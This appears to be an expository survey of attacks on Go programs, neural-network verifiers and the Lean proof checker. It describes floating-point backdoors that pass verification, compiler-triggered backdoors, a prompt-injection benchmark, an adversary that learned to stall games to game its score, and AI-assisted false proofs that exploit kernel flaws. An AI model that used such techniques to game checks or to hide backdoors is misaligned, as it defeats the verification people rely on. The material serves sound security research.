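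As the transformer and a small convolutional network trained, both became stronger at ordinary Go but easier for the original adversary to beat. This is direct evidence against the premise that stronger systems are safer.

A later design looks more promising but has had an easier test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two kinds of network. It reports that the cyclic adversary's average success rate fell from 70% to 24%, and it leaves other attack strategies to future work. KataGo's earlier repairs also did well against existing attacks, so the important test would be a new adversary trained against this design. KataGo has also kept training since May 2024, so the win rates in the table describe older networks.

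The rule about passing made the first trick impossible, whereas training on examples taught KataGo to handle some rings but not others. But in some positions passing is the best move, and another adversary learned to create those positions and win because the victim was not allowed to pass.

### Stating the attacker's goal as a score

The method behind these attacks also works outside Go. The analyst keeps the target fixed, defines a score that is high when the attacker succeeds, and lets an optimiser change the attacker to raise it. For a Go program v and an adversary a, the search is for

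a* = the a that maximises P(a beats v)

In self-play, v changes along with a, so a trick that works soon stops working. When v stays fixed, the optimiser can keep refining any trick that wins, even one that gives up most of the board. Wang and colleagues didn't know about the weakness with rings until their adversary found it. Inspired by the trained adversary's behaviour, they also wrote some simple attacks by hand, such as playing random moves near the edge or mirroring the opponent, but none worked well against the victim with the passing rule.

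A good score also rewards partial progress, which undirected fuzzing does not do. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies the idea to models that generate the moves of a board game and should only ever generate legal ones. Its most direct attack considers each legal move m and calculates

score(m) = the highest probability that the model gives to any illegal reply after m

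and then plays the move with the highest score. Even if the model replies legally this time, the score shows whether the attacker is getting closer to an error. An older attack, included for comparison, plays the moves that the model considers least likely. This leads to unusual positions, but it doesn't aim at an illegal reply.

The optimiser will also exploit mistakes in the score. While Tseng and colleagues were training the gift adversary, it learned to drag games out until they reached the move limit, when the training program scored the board as it stood. At one point 59% of games ended this way. The researchers worried that the adversary was learning to stall in positions it would lose if play continued. They therefore began to count these games as losses, and later as worse than any ordinary loss, after which the stalling stopped.

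### Cost and access

Training the ring adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, won 94% of its games against the protected victim at 4,096 visits. Defending against a known attack took far less computing power than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much on attack as on defence.

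The attacker also needs a target that stays the same and answers a huge number of queries. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the owner of an online service could make this harder by updating the model while someone is trying to learn an exploit. But an attack developed on a public system could still work on a private one. The ring adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although it had trained only on KataGo and kept predicting KataGo's moves. Pelrine needed only the game records to learn the attack.

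Some searches don't require training an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for situations where a program plays badly. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps a varied collection of good results instead of only the best one. That might help with a problem in the Go experiments, where an adversary that found one successful kind of ring tended to keep refining it. Language models can also carry out some searches for attacks.

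### What a failed search shows

Tseng and colleagues measure a program's robustness by the computing power needed to train an adversary that beats it in a given share of games, w:

R(v, w) = the smallest training cost of any a for which P(a beats v) ≥ w

Every successful attack puts an upper limit on R, because the least demanding attack can't require more resources than one already found. A failed search doesn't establish a lower limit, since a different starting point or training method might have found a less demanding attack.

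In their own experiments, one adversary trained against the final KataGo from the nine rounds reached an 81% win rate at 512 visits but stopped improving at 4% at 4,096 visits. Someone who had trained only that adversary might have concluded that KataGo was safe with more search. But the ninth adversary already beat the same network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight also did poorly against the networks they were trained to beat, yet the ninth adversary later beat all three networks.

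The progress of a search is also a poor guide to how much more computation it will need. The original ring adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Wang and colleagues estimated by eye that their retrained adversary might need about 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues started from that adversary and reached a 75% win rate against the May 2024 network with only 293 more GPU-days. This suggests that a defender shouldn't rely on such forecasts, though it doesn't refute the estimate, because the networks and win rates differ.

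*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, applies this lesson by rewording malicious instructions until they get past whichever defence is installed. If the defender trains a detector on the reworded instructions, the benchmark runs the same search against the new detector, so the attacker always adapts to the latest defence. The defences that held up best were CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict where the inputs to an agent's tools may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

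## Neural networks proved robust, then fooled through rounding error

If Tseng and colleagues had failed to beat KataGo, that would not have shown it was safe, because another search might have succeeded. For some neural networks, a mathematical proof can rule out every attack of a certain kind. Researchers have still fooled networks covered by such proofs, because the proofs assumed exact arithmetic and computers round numbers.

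### What a robustness proof says

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. The network gives each possible label a score, and its answer is the label with the highest score. Changes too small for a person to notice can alter the answer. A robustness proof rules this out around a particular image x:

for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, answer(x′) = answer(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images, often measured as the largest change to any pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and r = 0.1, an attacker may change every pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. The proof shows that the answer stays the same, but not that it is right.

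Equivalently, the network is robust at x if the margin, m(x′), is above zero for every allowed x′. The margin is the score of the original label at x′ minus the highest score of any other label.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove this. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, but large networks can take impractically long. An incomplete verifier saves time by calculating a range wide enough to contain every margin the network could produce. If the whole range is above zero, the network is robust. If not, either the network is vulnerable or the range was too wide, and the result doesn't show which. Both types are supposed to be sound, meaning they never certify a network that isn't robust.

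### The premise about arithmetic

Many verifiers treat the network as a function of exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result after each operation. The order of the operations can therefore matter. In the standard 64-bit format,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Suppose a network reports a stop sign only if this sum is greater than 0.6. A computer that adds the first two numbers first will report a stop sign, and one that adds the last two first will not. A proof using real numbers would show that the network never reports a stop sign, which is false on the first computer. The error is tiny, so it changes the answer only when the sum is very close to the threshold. Real networks add far more than three numbers, often in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, so their rounding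 errors can be larger.

Rounding can also break a property that seems obvious from a formula. In exact arithmetic, the function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use, never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

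### Contradicting a complete verifier

People had already noticed that two verifiers, Reluplex and MIPVerify, occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tried to produce such errors deliberately. They chose MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a commercial optimisation program, or solver, to find the smallest margin in the allowed region. They used small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

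Rounding matters most where the margin is almost zero, so the researchers first made an image with almost no margin. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Lowering the brightness multiplier by less than another ten-millionth would have made certification fail. Next, they found the allowed image with the smallest margin by asking the verifier to prove a slightly larger margin than the network had, because a complete verifier returns a counterexample when a claim is false. Finally, they ran this image through the real network and made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels, keeping those that lowered the margin. After 1,000 rounds, they checked whether the network's classification had changed.

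They tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the network's main operation, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors (GPUs). In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. One implementation, which gains speed by allowing larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. In 18 cases, the image from the verifier fooled the network without any random changes.

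Jia and Rinard had darkened the images to bring them to the edge of provable robustness, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of such proofs are wrong in practice. But a complete verifier's guarantee is supposed to have no exceptions, so a single case would have been enough to refute it.

### Networks built to pass verification

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, was harder to fool. Its wide ranges left some room for rounding errors, and it did not certify any of the darkened digits. Jia and Rinard therefore assumed a stronger attacker who supplies both the network and the images. This is realistic if, for example, a company accepts outside networks that pass verification.

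Researchers built a network with two labels. The first label's score came from a neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. They chose the numbers so that, in exact arithmetic, the input would never rise above zero for any allowed image. The first label would then always score 0 and lose to the second, which always scored 10⁻⁷. The verifier CROWN certified the network, but rounding on a real computer could push the first score above 10⁻⁷. The researchers found images that did this on all five implementations. An attacker could multiply both scores by ten million to make them look normal.

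*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) shows how to make rounding matter even when the margin is large. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020, but 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. The attack uses a neuron that sums 1 and two huge numbers that cancel out. The network added the 1 last and kept it, but MIPVerify's solver added the numbers in a different order, which its users cannot easily control, and lost the 1.

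They used this neuron as the switch for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts when the input contains a secret trigger. The top-left pixel is always black in MNIST, and the trigger was making it brighter than 0.05. When the trigger was present, the network added one to its answer, so it classified a 3 as a 4. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by 0.1 could add the trigger to any image, so every test image was vulnerable. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% were vulnerable, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

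Zombori and colleagues showed in a simpler network that an attacker can hide the conspicuously huge numbers by spreading them over 20 or 50 layers as products of ordinary-looking numbers. They also proposed a defence: changing every weight in the network at random by up to a billionth of its value. This didn't affect accuracy, but it disrupted the exact cancellation of huge numbers that the attack needs. About half the time, the backdoor turned off permanently. When it stayed on, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of test images. The verifier still doesn't account for how the network does its arithmetic, however, and they expected other numerical attacks to work.

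Using a more precise verifier would not solve the problem either, since the attacker could instead make the deployed network lose the 1 to rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes later backdoors triggered by the environment where the network runs, such as its order of addition or numerical precision, so the attacker doesn't need to change the input.

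### Does caution absorb the rounding?

Murray's own experiments concern a faster kind of incomplete verifier, called a Lipschitz-based certifier. It calculates a number L that limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance, and certifies an image if

m(x) > L·r

This takes milliseconds. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier whose developers proved its code correct. It calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own, but it assumes that the network makes none either. Since L is usually an overestimate of how quickly the margin falls, it seemed possible that the overestimate would make up for the network's rounding.

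Murray found that it does not always do so. For images very close to the point where the network's answer changes, the certifier issued false certificates on all three networks tested, but only for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual distances.

The result changed when Murray let the attacker choose the weights. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, and made the next layer subtract its effect. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes produced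 at least 204 false certificates for a network that classifies clothing (Fashion MNIST) and 370 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

Rounding is therefore a minor concern for someone who verifies a network they trained themselves and only cares about ordinary images, but a serious one for anyone who uses a certificate to decide whether to trust a network someone else trained.

### Repairs and their cost

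Jia and Rinard reject adding a small safety margin, such as verifying a network for r = 0.1 and claiming only r = 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough, and an attacker who designs the network can make the errors bigger. They suggest restricting the network to multiples of fixed values, coarse enough that rounding can remove the errors completely, or calculating bounds that account for every rounding error, though such bounds hold only for particular ways of running the network.

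Another option is to verify the code that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 examples, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict 11% of the time and the wrong one 3% of the time. They are designed to handle floating-point arithmetic, but they are not yet practical for verifying networks.

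Murray keeps the fast Lipschitz check and adds an allowance calculated for each network and image. Let c be the margin that the computer calculates, E₁ the largest possible rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ the largest at any allowed x′. Then

c(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₂ ≥ m(x) − L·r − E₂ ≥ c(x) − E₁ − L·r − E₂

The first step goes from the computer's margin to the exact one because L, which the second step uses, applies only to exact arithmetic. The third step returns to the computer's margin. If the last expression is above zero, the answer stays the same for every allowed image that the computer can represent. To find E₁ and E₂, the certifier calculates how much each layer can magnify earlier errors and how much new error it can add. It also checks that no number becomes too large to store.

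The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It also rejects some that may be true. A developer can recover some of these before deployment by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual errors. The table shows the percentage of test cases that each version certified. HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements, and the EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

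| Test data | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The downside is small except on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images contain many more numbers, and their certificates cover a smaller distance, so rounding errors are larger relative to that distance. Network size does not explain the exception, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture.

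Certifying an image took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a calculation that took up to about three minutes for each network. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a GPU. Even after Murray modified it in its favour, ERAN lost most of its certificates on three of the five image networks.

Murray's networks were tiny compared with a modern language model. They had between five and twelve hidden layers of 128 to 1,024 neurons, and the smallest had 216,000 parameters. The method also certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a serious limitation because AI hardware often uses 16 or even 8 bits. Murray had the theory checked by computer, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unproved Python.

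Other verifiers handle larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include a network with 138 million parameters. But Murray lists the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, among the verifiers that still assume exact arithmetic. PyRAT, which came third, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

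### Comparing the proof with what runs

An analyst can search for attacks like these by writing down the computation the proof covers and the one that actually runs, then listing the differences. The running program may use numbers with fewer digits, add them in a different order, or run a version of the network that another program rewrote to make it faster. For each difference, the analyst asks where it could change an answer and whether an attacker could make the difference larger.

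*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied deep-learning compilers, which turn a trained network into faster code for particular hardware. The researchers first ran 100 random test images through several networks before and after compilation. The scores differed by less than a millionth and the answers never changed, so a developer could easily have concluded that compilation was harmless.

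But a small difference can change the answer if an input's top two scores are almost equal. Chen and colleagues looked for such inputs in 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, and in 31 of them found triggers that changed the answer after compilation. They also built networks with a backdoor that had no effect until somebody compiled them with an unmodified compiler. Four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong with these networks before compilation, but the trigger worked every time afterward.

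It can be difficult to determine exactly what arithmetic a neural network performs when it runs. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a language model's numerical output for one request could depend on how many others the GPU processed at the same time. With the hardware, software and number of requests fixed, the results were bit-for-bit identical, except in a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, exactly reproduced the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA GPUs on a CPU. In principle, a verifier could therefore model the GPU's actual arithmetic, but a proof about one setup might not hold for another.

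The analyst also has to check that an apparent counterexample contradicts what the certificate guarantees. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports attacks on several kinds of certificate, including one for randomised smoothing, a method in which a network votes on many noisy copies of an image. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) could not reproduce that attack and suggests a possible reason. The certificate concerns the label the network is most likely to choose for a noisy copy. Nobody can calculate that label exactly, and a limited number of votes can favour another label by chance. A changed result therefore refutes the certificate only if there are enough votes to rule out chance. The second paper still proposes correcting the rounding, in case the attack does work.

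The 2026 competition's rules addressed a similar question. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, to allow for rounding. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one verifier could then prove a property while another refuted a slightly looser version of it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now require the input to stay exactly within the limits, and they run that input on a fixed version of one program. If the output breaks the property only when they allow an error of 10⁻⁴, the verifier that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against a verifier that claimed a proof. The organisers acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary could still be valid on one computer and invalid on another.

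## Software proved correct in Lean, and the errors found around the proof

Proofs about neural networks usually concern an idealised network with exact arithmetic. In Lean, a programmer can prove properties of the same source code that the computer compiles and runs, which leaves less room for a mismatch between what was proved and what runs. In early 2026, an AI model wrote a compression program called lean-zip in Lean and proved it correct. In April, a Claude agent spent a night attacking lean-zip and found two flaws, both in parts the proof didn't cover. That summer, people and AI models attacked the program that checks Lean's proofs and got it to accept false proofs.

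### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Mathematicians now use it too. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Kevin Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

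A Lean user writes a statement and then proves it, usually with tactics, which are small programs that fill in the steps of a proof. Anyone can write new tactics. Lean turns the result into a proof term, a complete record of the argument, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks that record against the rules of Lean's logic. A tactic can therefore be buggy or even malicious without doing harm, as long as the kernel rejects any bad proof terms it produces.

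A flaw in the kernel is serious because it could let someone prove `False`, a statement that should have no proof in Lean. A contradiction implies every other statement, so they could then prove that 0 = 1, or that a faulty program is correct.

### What lean-zip's main theorem guarantees

The lean-zip project is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library written in C. De Moura (2026) introduced it in *Lean*, a March talk, with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, runs the project, and Liang (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 Claude Code sessions on it.

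Its main theorem covers any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) and any compression level. If lean-zip compresses the data and then decompresses the result, it returns exactly the original data, with no error:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

"Every possible input" therefore has a size limit, but the theorem still covers far more than anyone could test.

The theorem also omits properties that a user might expect. It does not require the compressed data to be smaller, so a program that returned everything unchanged would satisfy it. More importantly for security, it covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed. An attacker would send a specially crafted file, and the theorem guarantees nothing about what lean-zip does with it.

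### A night of fuzzing

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, Kiran Gopinathan describes the results of testing lean-zip over a weekend in April 2026. Gopinathan deleted all the theorems, specifications and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, because an agent that knew about the proofs might have given up early. Gopinathan also removed lean-zip's optional links to the original C library so that Claude would attack only the Lean code.

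Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, running a program on many machine-generated inputs to see which make it fail. Completely random files are of little use because a decompressor rejects nearly all of them immediately. AFL++, the fuzzer Claude used, makes small changes to sample files and keeps any altered file that makes the program run code it had not run before.

Claude started with 359 sample files and ran 16 copies of the fuzzer in parallel. The copies covered six ways of getting data into lean-zip, such as opening a ZIP archive or decompressing a gzip file. Claude also built versions of the program that report invalid memory accesses, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, four inputs had crashed the program. None of the crashes came from a memory error in lean-zip's own code.

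That is an impressive result for a program that reads compressed files, since C programs that do this have a long record of memory errors. But the main theorem is about getting the same data back, not memory safety. Claude, which still did not know that anyone had verified the code, credited Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors in any Lean program. The fuzzing is therefore better evidence for writing such software in a language like Lean than for the value of this theorem.

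### How a 156-byte file overflowed the memory

A ZIP archive records the size of each compressed file inside it. lean-zip read this number and requested that many bytes from Lean's runtime, the supporting code that handles memory and files for every Lean program. It did not check that the archive was large enough to contain them.

The runtime needs 24 bytes for its own records, so for n bytes of data it reserves 24 + n. It stores this sum as a 64-bit number, which can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1 and wraps round to zero beyond that, like a car's mileage counter. If the archive claims the largest possible size, the calculation is

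24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes, too few even for its own records, and reads up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of the file into them, causing a buffer overflow. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger it. Every version of Lean 4 at the time had the flaw, and Gopinathan could reproduce it without lean-zip in a five-line program. A Lean contributor proposed a fix after Gopinathan reported it.

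If the archive claims a somewhat smaller size, such as several exabytes, the sum does not wrap around. The runtime tries and fails to reserve the memory, and lean-zip crashes. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the stated size with the size of the archive. This flaw was in lean-zip itself, in the module that reads archives, which had no theorems even before Gopinathan deleted those in the other modules.

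The two flaws also formed a single attack path. The attacker chose the number, the unproved module passed it on, and the runtime mishandled it. A size check in the module would have stopped both problems in lean-zip, but other Lean programs would still have used the faulty runtime.

The proof could not have revealed the overflow, because it assumes that the runtime can create any array the program requests. It does not model the addition of 24, just as the seL4 proof does not model timing.

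### Did the proof fail?

Some readers thought Gopinathan's title was unfair, because the theorem was true and the kernel had checked it correctly. One commenter on Hacker News defended the title, arguing that the question was whether the proof covered everything in the program, not whether it was correct, and that most users would take the program to be the code that actually runs. Another replied that programmers understand formal verification to be about a specific body of source code, not the finished program with everything it depends on.

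The objection is correct about the proof, and Gopinathan agrees with it. In the post, Gopinathan describes the two flaws as outside what the proofs cover, calls the lack of memory errors in the Lean code the remarkable result, and concludes that the strength of a verification depends on which questions people thought of asking and which underlying parts they decided to rely on. But a security claim about lean-zip has to cover the finished program, since that is what an attacker sends files to. De Moura's slogan encouraged people to treat the proof as evidence that the finished program was secure.

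Another reader, on Hacker News (2026), pointed out that a memory allocator has a fairly simple specification too: it should never hand out overlapping blocks, lose a block or crash. Somebody could therefore try to prove the runtime's allocator correct.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

lean-zip's proof also depends on the kernel, and people had long relied on the kernel without expecting anyone to attack it. In a 2023 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), where Lean's users talk, one participant observed that "we don't usually use Lean proofs in adversarial situations". The most realistic attack they could think of was a dishonest scientist faking impressive results.

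This changed when AI models began to write many proofs. A model may get a proof accepted more easily by exploiting a flaw in the checker than by proving the theorem. Lean's current guidance, *Validating a Lean Proof*, therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones.

Two flaws in Lean's kernel became known in one week of July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit this flaw only by running code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already fake a proof in cruder ways.

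The other flaw attracted more attention because it allowed a "disproof" of the famous Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the Lean disproof, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, which showed that the fault was in Lean.

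*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong. Programmers can define a new type in Lean by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a tree could consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is "nested" because it puts trees inside another type, the list. The kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type and checks that instead.

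Some types have a parameter that none of their values use. The kernel dropped such a parameter when it built the auxiliary type, so it never checked the expression supplied for it. An attacker could supply a meaningless expression and use it to prove `False`. Lean's normal front end would have caught the expression, so the attacker had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

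nanoda did check that position. But the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated flaw. When an expression extracted one part of a structure, nanoda did not verify that the structure had the type the expression named. The expression that Lean's kernel skipped was of exactly this kind. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's flaw separately, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before anyone reported Lean's.

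Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. The difference matters because an attacker could use public bug reports to find a known flaw in each checker and build one proof that exploits them all. Two checkers with separate flaws would then give much less protection than if they failed independently.

De Moura's team published a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day in *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Some people suggested restricting which programs can send definitions to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could still write the stored proof files directly or alter the computer's memory. The restriction would also have left the kernel's missing check in place.

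De Moura calls the flaw an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory. A mathematical result from October supports this. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) compares Lean's logic with ZFC, the standard set theory, plus an assumption about very large infinite sets, and proves that the two agree on every statement of second-order arithmetic, which concerns whole numbers and sets of them. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so a genuine disproof in Lean's logic would also exist in that set theory. But the result covers only the logic, and the kernel that implements it can still have bugs.

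### More false proofs in August

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura's comment, "This is going to keep happening". By 1 August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched the kernel with the company's AI models and found several more programming mistakes. Three more ways to prove `False` followed later in August, and the release notes for *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explain how each worked.

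One error involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never accepts a false equality, but it misses some true ones. For example, it can confirm that a equals b and that b equals c but fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored successful results by putting equal expressions in one group. Once it had compared a with b and b with c, all three were in the same group, so it accepted that a equals c. That result was correct, but it depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made. An OpenAI agent used this to create a definition whose parts contradicted each other.

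Lean's kernel also had a bad default. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so the kernel must prevent anyone from extracting different data from different proofs of the same statement. When the kernel could not determine whether an expression was a statement, it assumed that it wasn't and lifted this restriction, when it should have rejected the expression.

The remaining flaw was in the runtime and resembled the one in lean-zip. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when none remain. The counter had 32 bits and wrapped round to zero after about 4.3 billion references. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the counter wrap, so that the runtime freed an object still in use. The attacker could then use this error to prove `False`.

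| Flaw | Location | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | Kernel | Only an older version, because of its own flaw |
| Equality answers that depended on order | Kernel | No |
| Wrong default for unclear expressions | Kernel | Yes |
| Reference counter that wrapped round | Runtime | No |

Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant, Isabelle, wrote on 30 July in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared carrying proof terms around for such checkers to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Within a month there were several such cases. The independent checker nanoda rejected both exploits of the equality flaw and, according to de Moura, caught all the mistakes that Selsam had found by 1 August.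 It still accepted one of the false proofs, so a second checker helps but can also miss errors.

Paulson also criticized Lean's kernel for having built-in rules for types defined by listing their values. This criticism has held up better, since the Collatz flaw was in those rules. Isabelle's developers instead construct such types outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson admits that this work is like "breaking rocks" and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own.

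These flaws let through false proofs that somebody had built to exploit them, so they are not evidence against any particular published theorem. According to the release notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the three August exploits need deliberately constructed input rather than ordinary source code, so someone writing an honest proof would be very unlikely to trigger them by accident. Anyone who doubts a theorem can also recheck its proof with a corrected kernel.

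### Trail of Bits' marvellous proof

Lean can evaluate an expression in two ways. The kernel can calculate it step by step under the rules of the logic, which is slow, or Lean can compile it and run it as machine code, which is faster. The `native_decide` tactic uses the faster method and adds the result to the proof as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without checking. This adds the compiler to the trusted computing base.

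While experimenting with GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, the security company Trail of Bits found a case where Lean's slow method, which follows the logical definition, disagrees with its fast method, which runs compiled code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. If someone asks for one byte at a position astronomically far past the end of the text, the logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. The researchers used the slow method to prove that the extracted part was empty and the fast one to prove that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". They used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, whereas Anthropic's genuine Lean proof has 13 million lines.

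The kernel worked correctly, but the fake proof of Fermat's theorem relied on a false axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard ones, while the list for the fake proof included a fourth, which came from `native_decide`. Someone who looked only at the check marks in Lean's editor would not have noticed the extra axiom.

Lean's users already knew about this kind of problem. Irving (2025) had posted a calculation for which the kernel gave 2⁶⁴ − 1 and the compiled code gave 1, and a participant in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) described `native_decide` as "well-known to have soundness bugs". Lean's developers corrected the text function within five days of the report. This fixed one disagreement, but a proof that uses `native_decide` still assumes the compiled code always matches the logic.

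### Checking a proof from a stranger

The Lean Language Reference describes a series of increasingly strict checks and what each protects against. Lean 4.35.0, released in October 2026, added the last row of this table.

| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Gaps in this proof, honest mistakes in tactics | Gaps in earlier theorems that it uses |
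| Listing the axioms | Unfinished proofs, added axioms, `native_decide` | Kernel flaws, code that bypasses the kernel |
| lean4checker | Theorems that somebody added without a kernel check | Kernel flaws, corrupted proof files |
| comparator | Malicious code, a changed theorem statement | Kernel flaws, if it uses only Lean's kernel |
| `lake check --paranoid` | Flaws that the checkers do not share | Shared flaws, a badly chosen statement |

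Listing the axioms would have exposed the fake proof of Fermat's theorem but not the Collatz disproof, which exploited a kernel flaw. When Brossard used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1, Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms.

The comparator tool checks proofs from people or models that the user doesn't trust. According to Reservoir, the user writes the theorem statement in a separate file and lists the axioms they will allow. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports the proof term, and has the kernel check it outside the sandbox, where malicious code can't interfere. It also confirms that the proof is of the user's exact statement. Comparator stopped Hulin's attack, but according to the notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), two of the kernel flaws fixed by 10 August could make comparator accept an invalid proof unless it also ran a checker such as nanoda.

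The newest command checks a proof with Lean's own kernel and four others. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, assuming the set theory is consistent. This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof. Con-leche is still fast, checking the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

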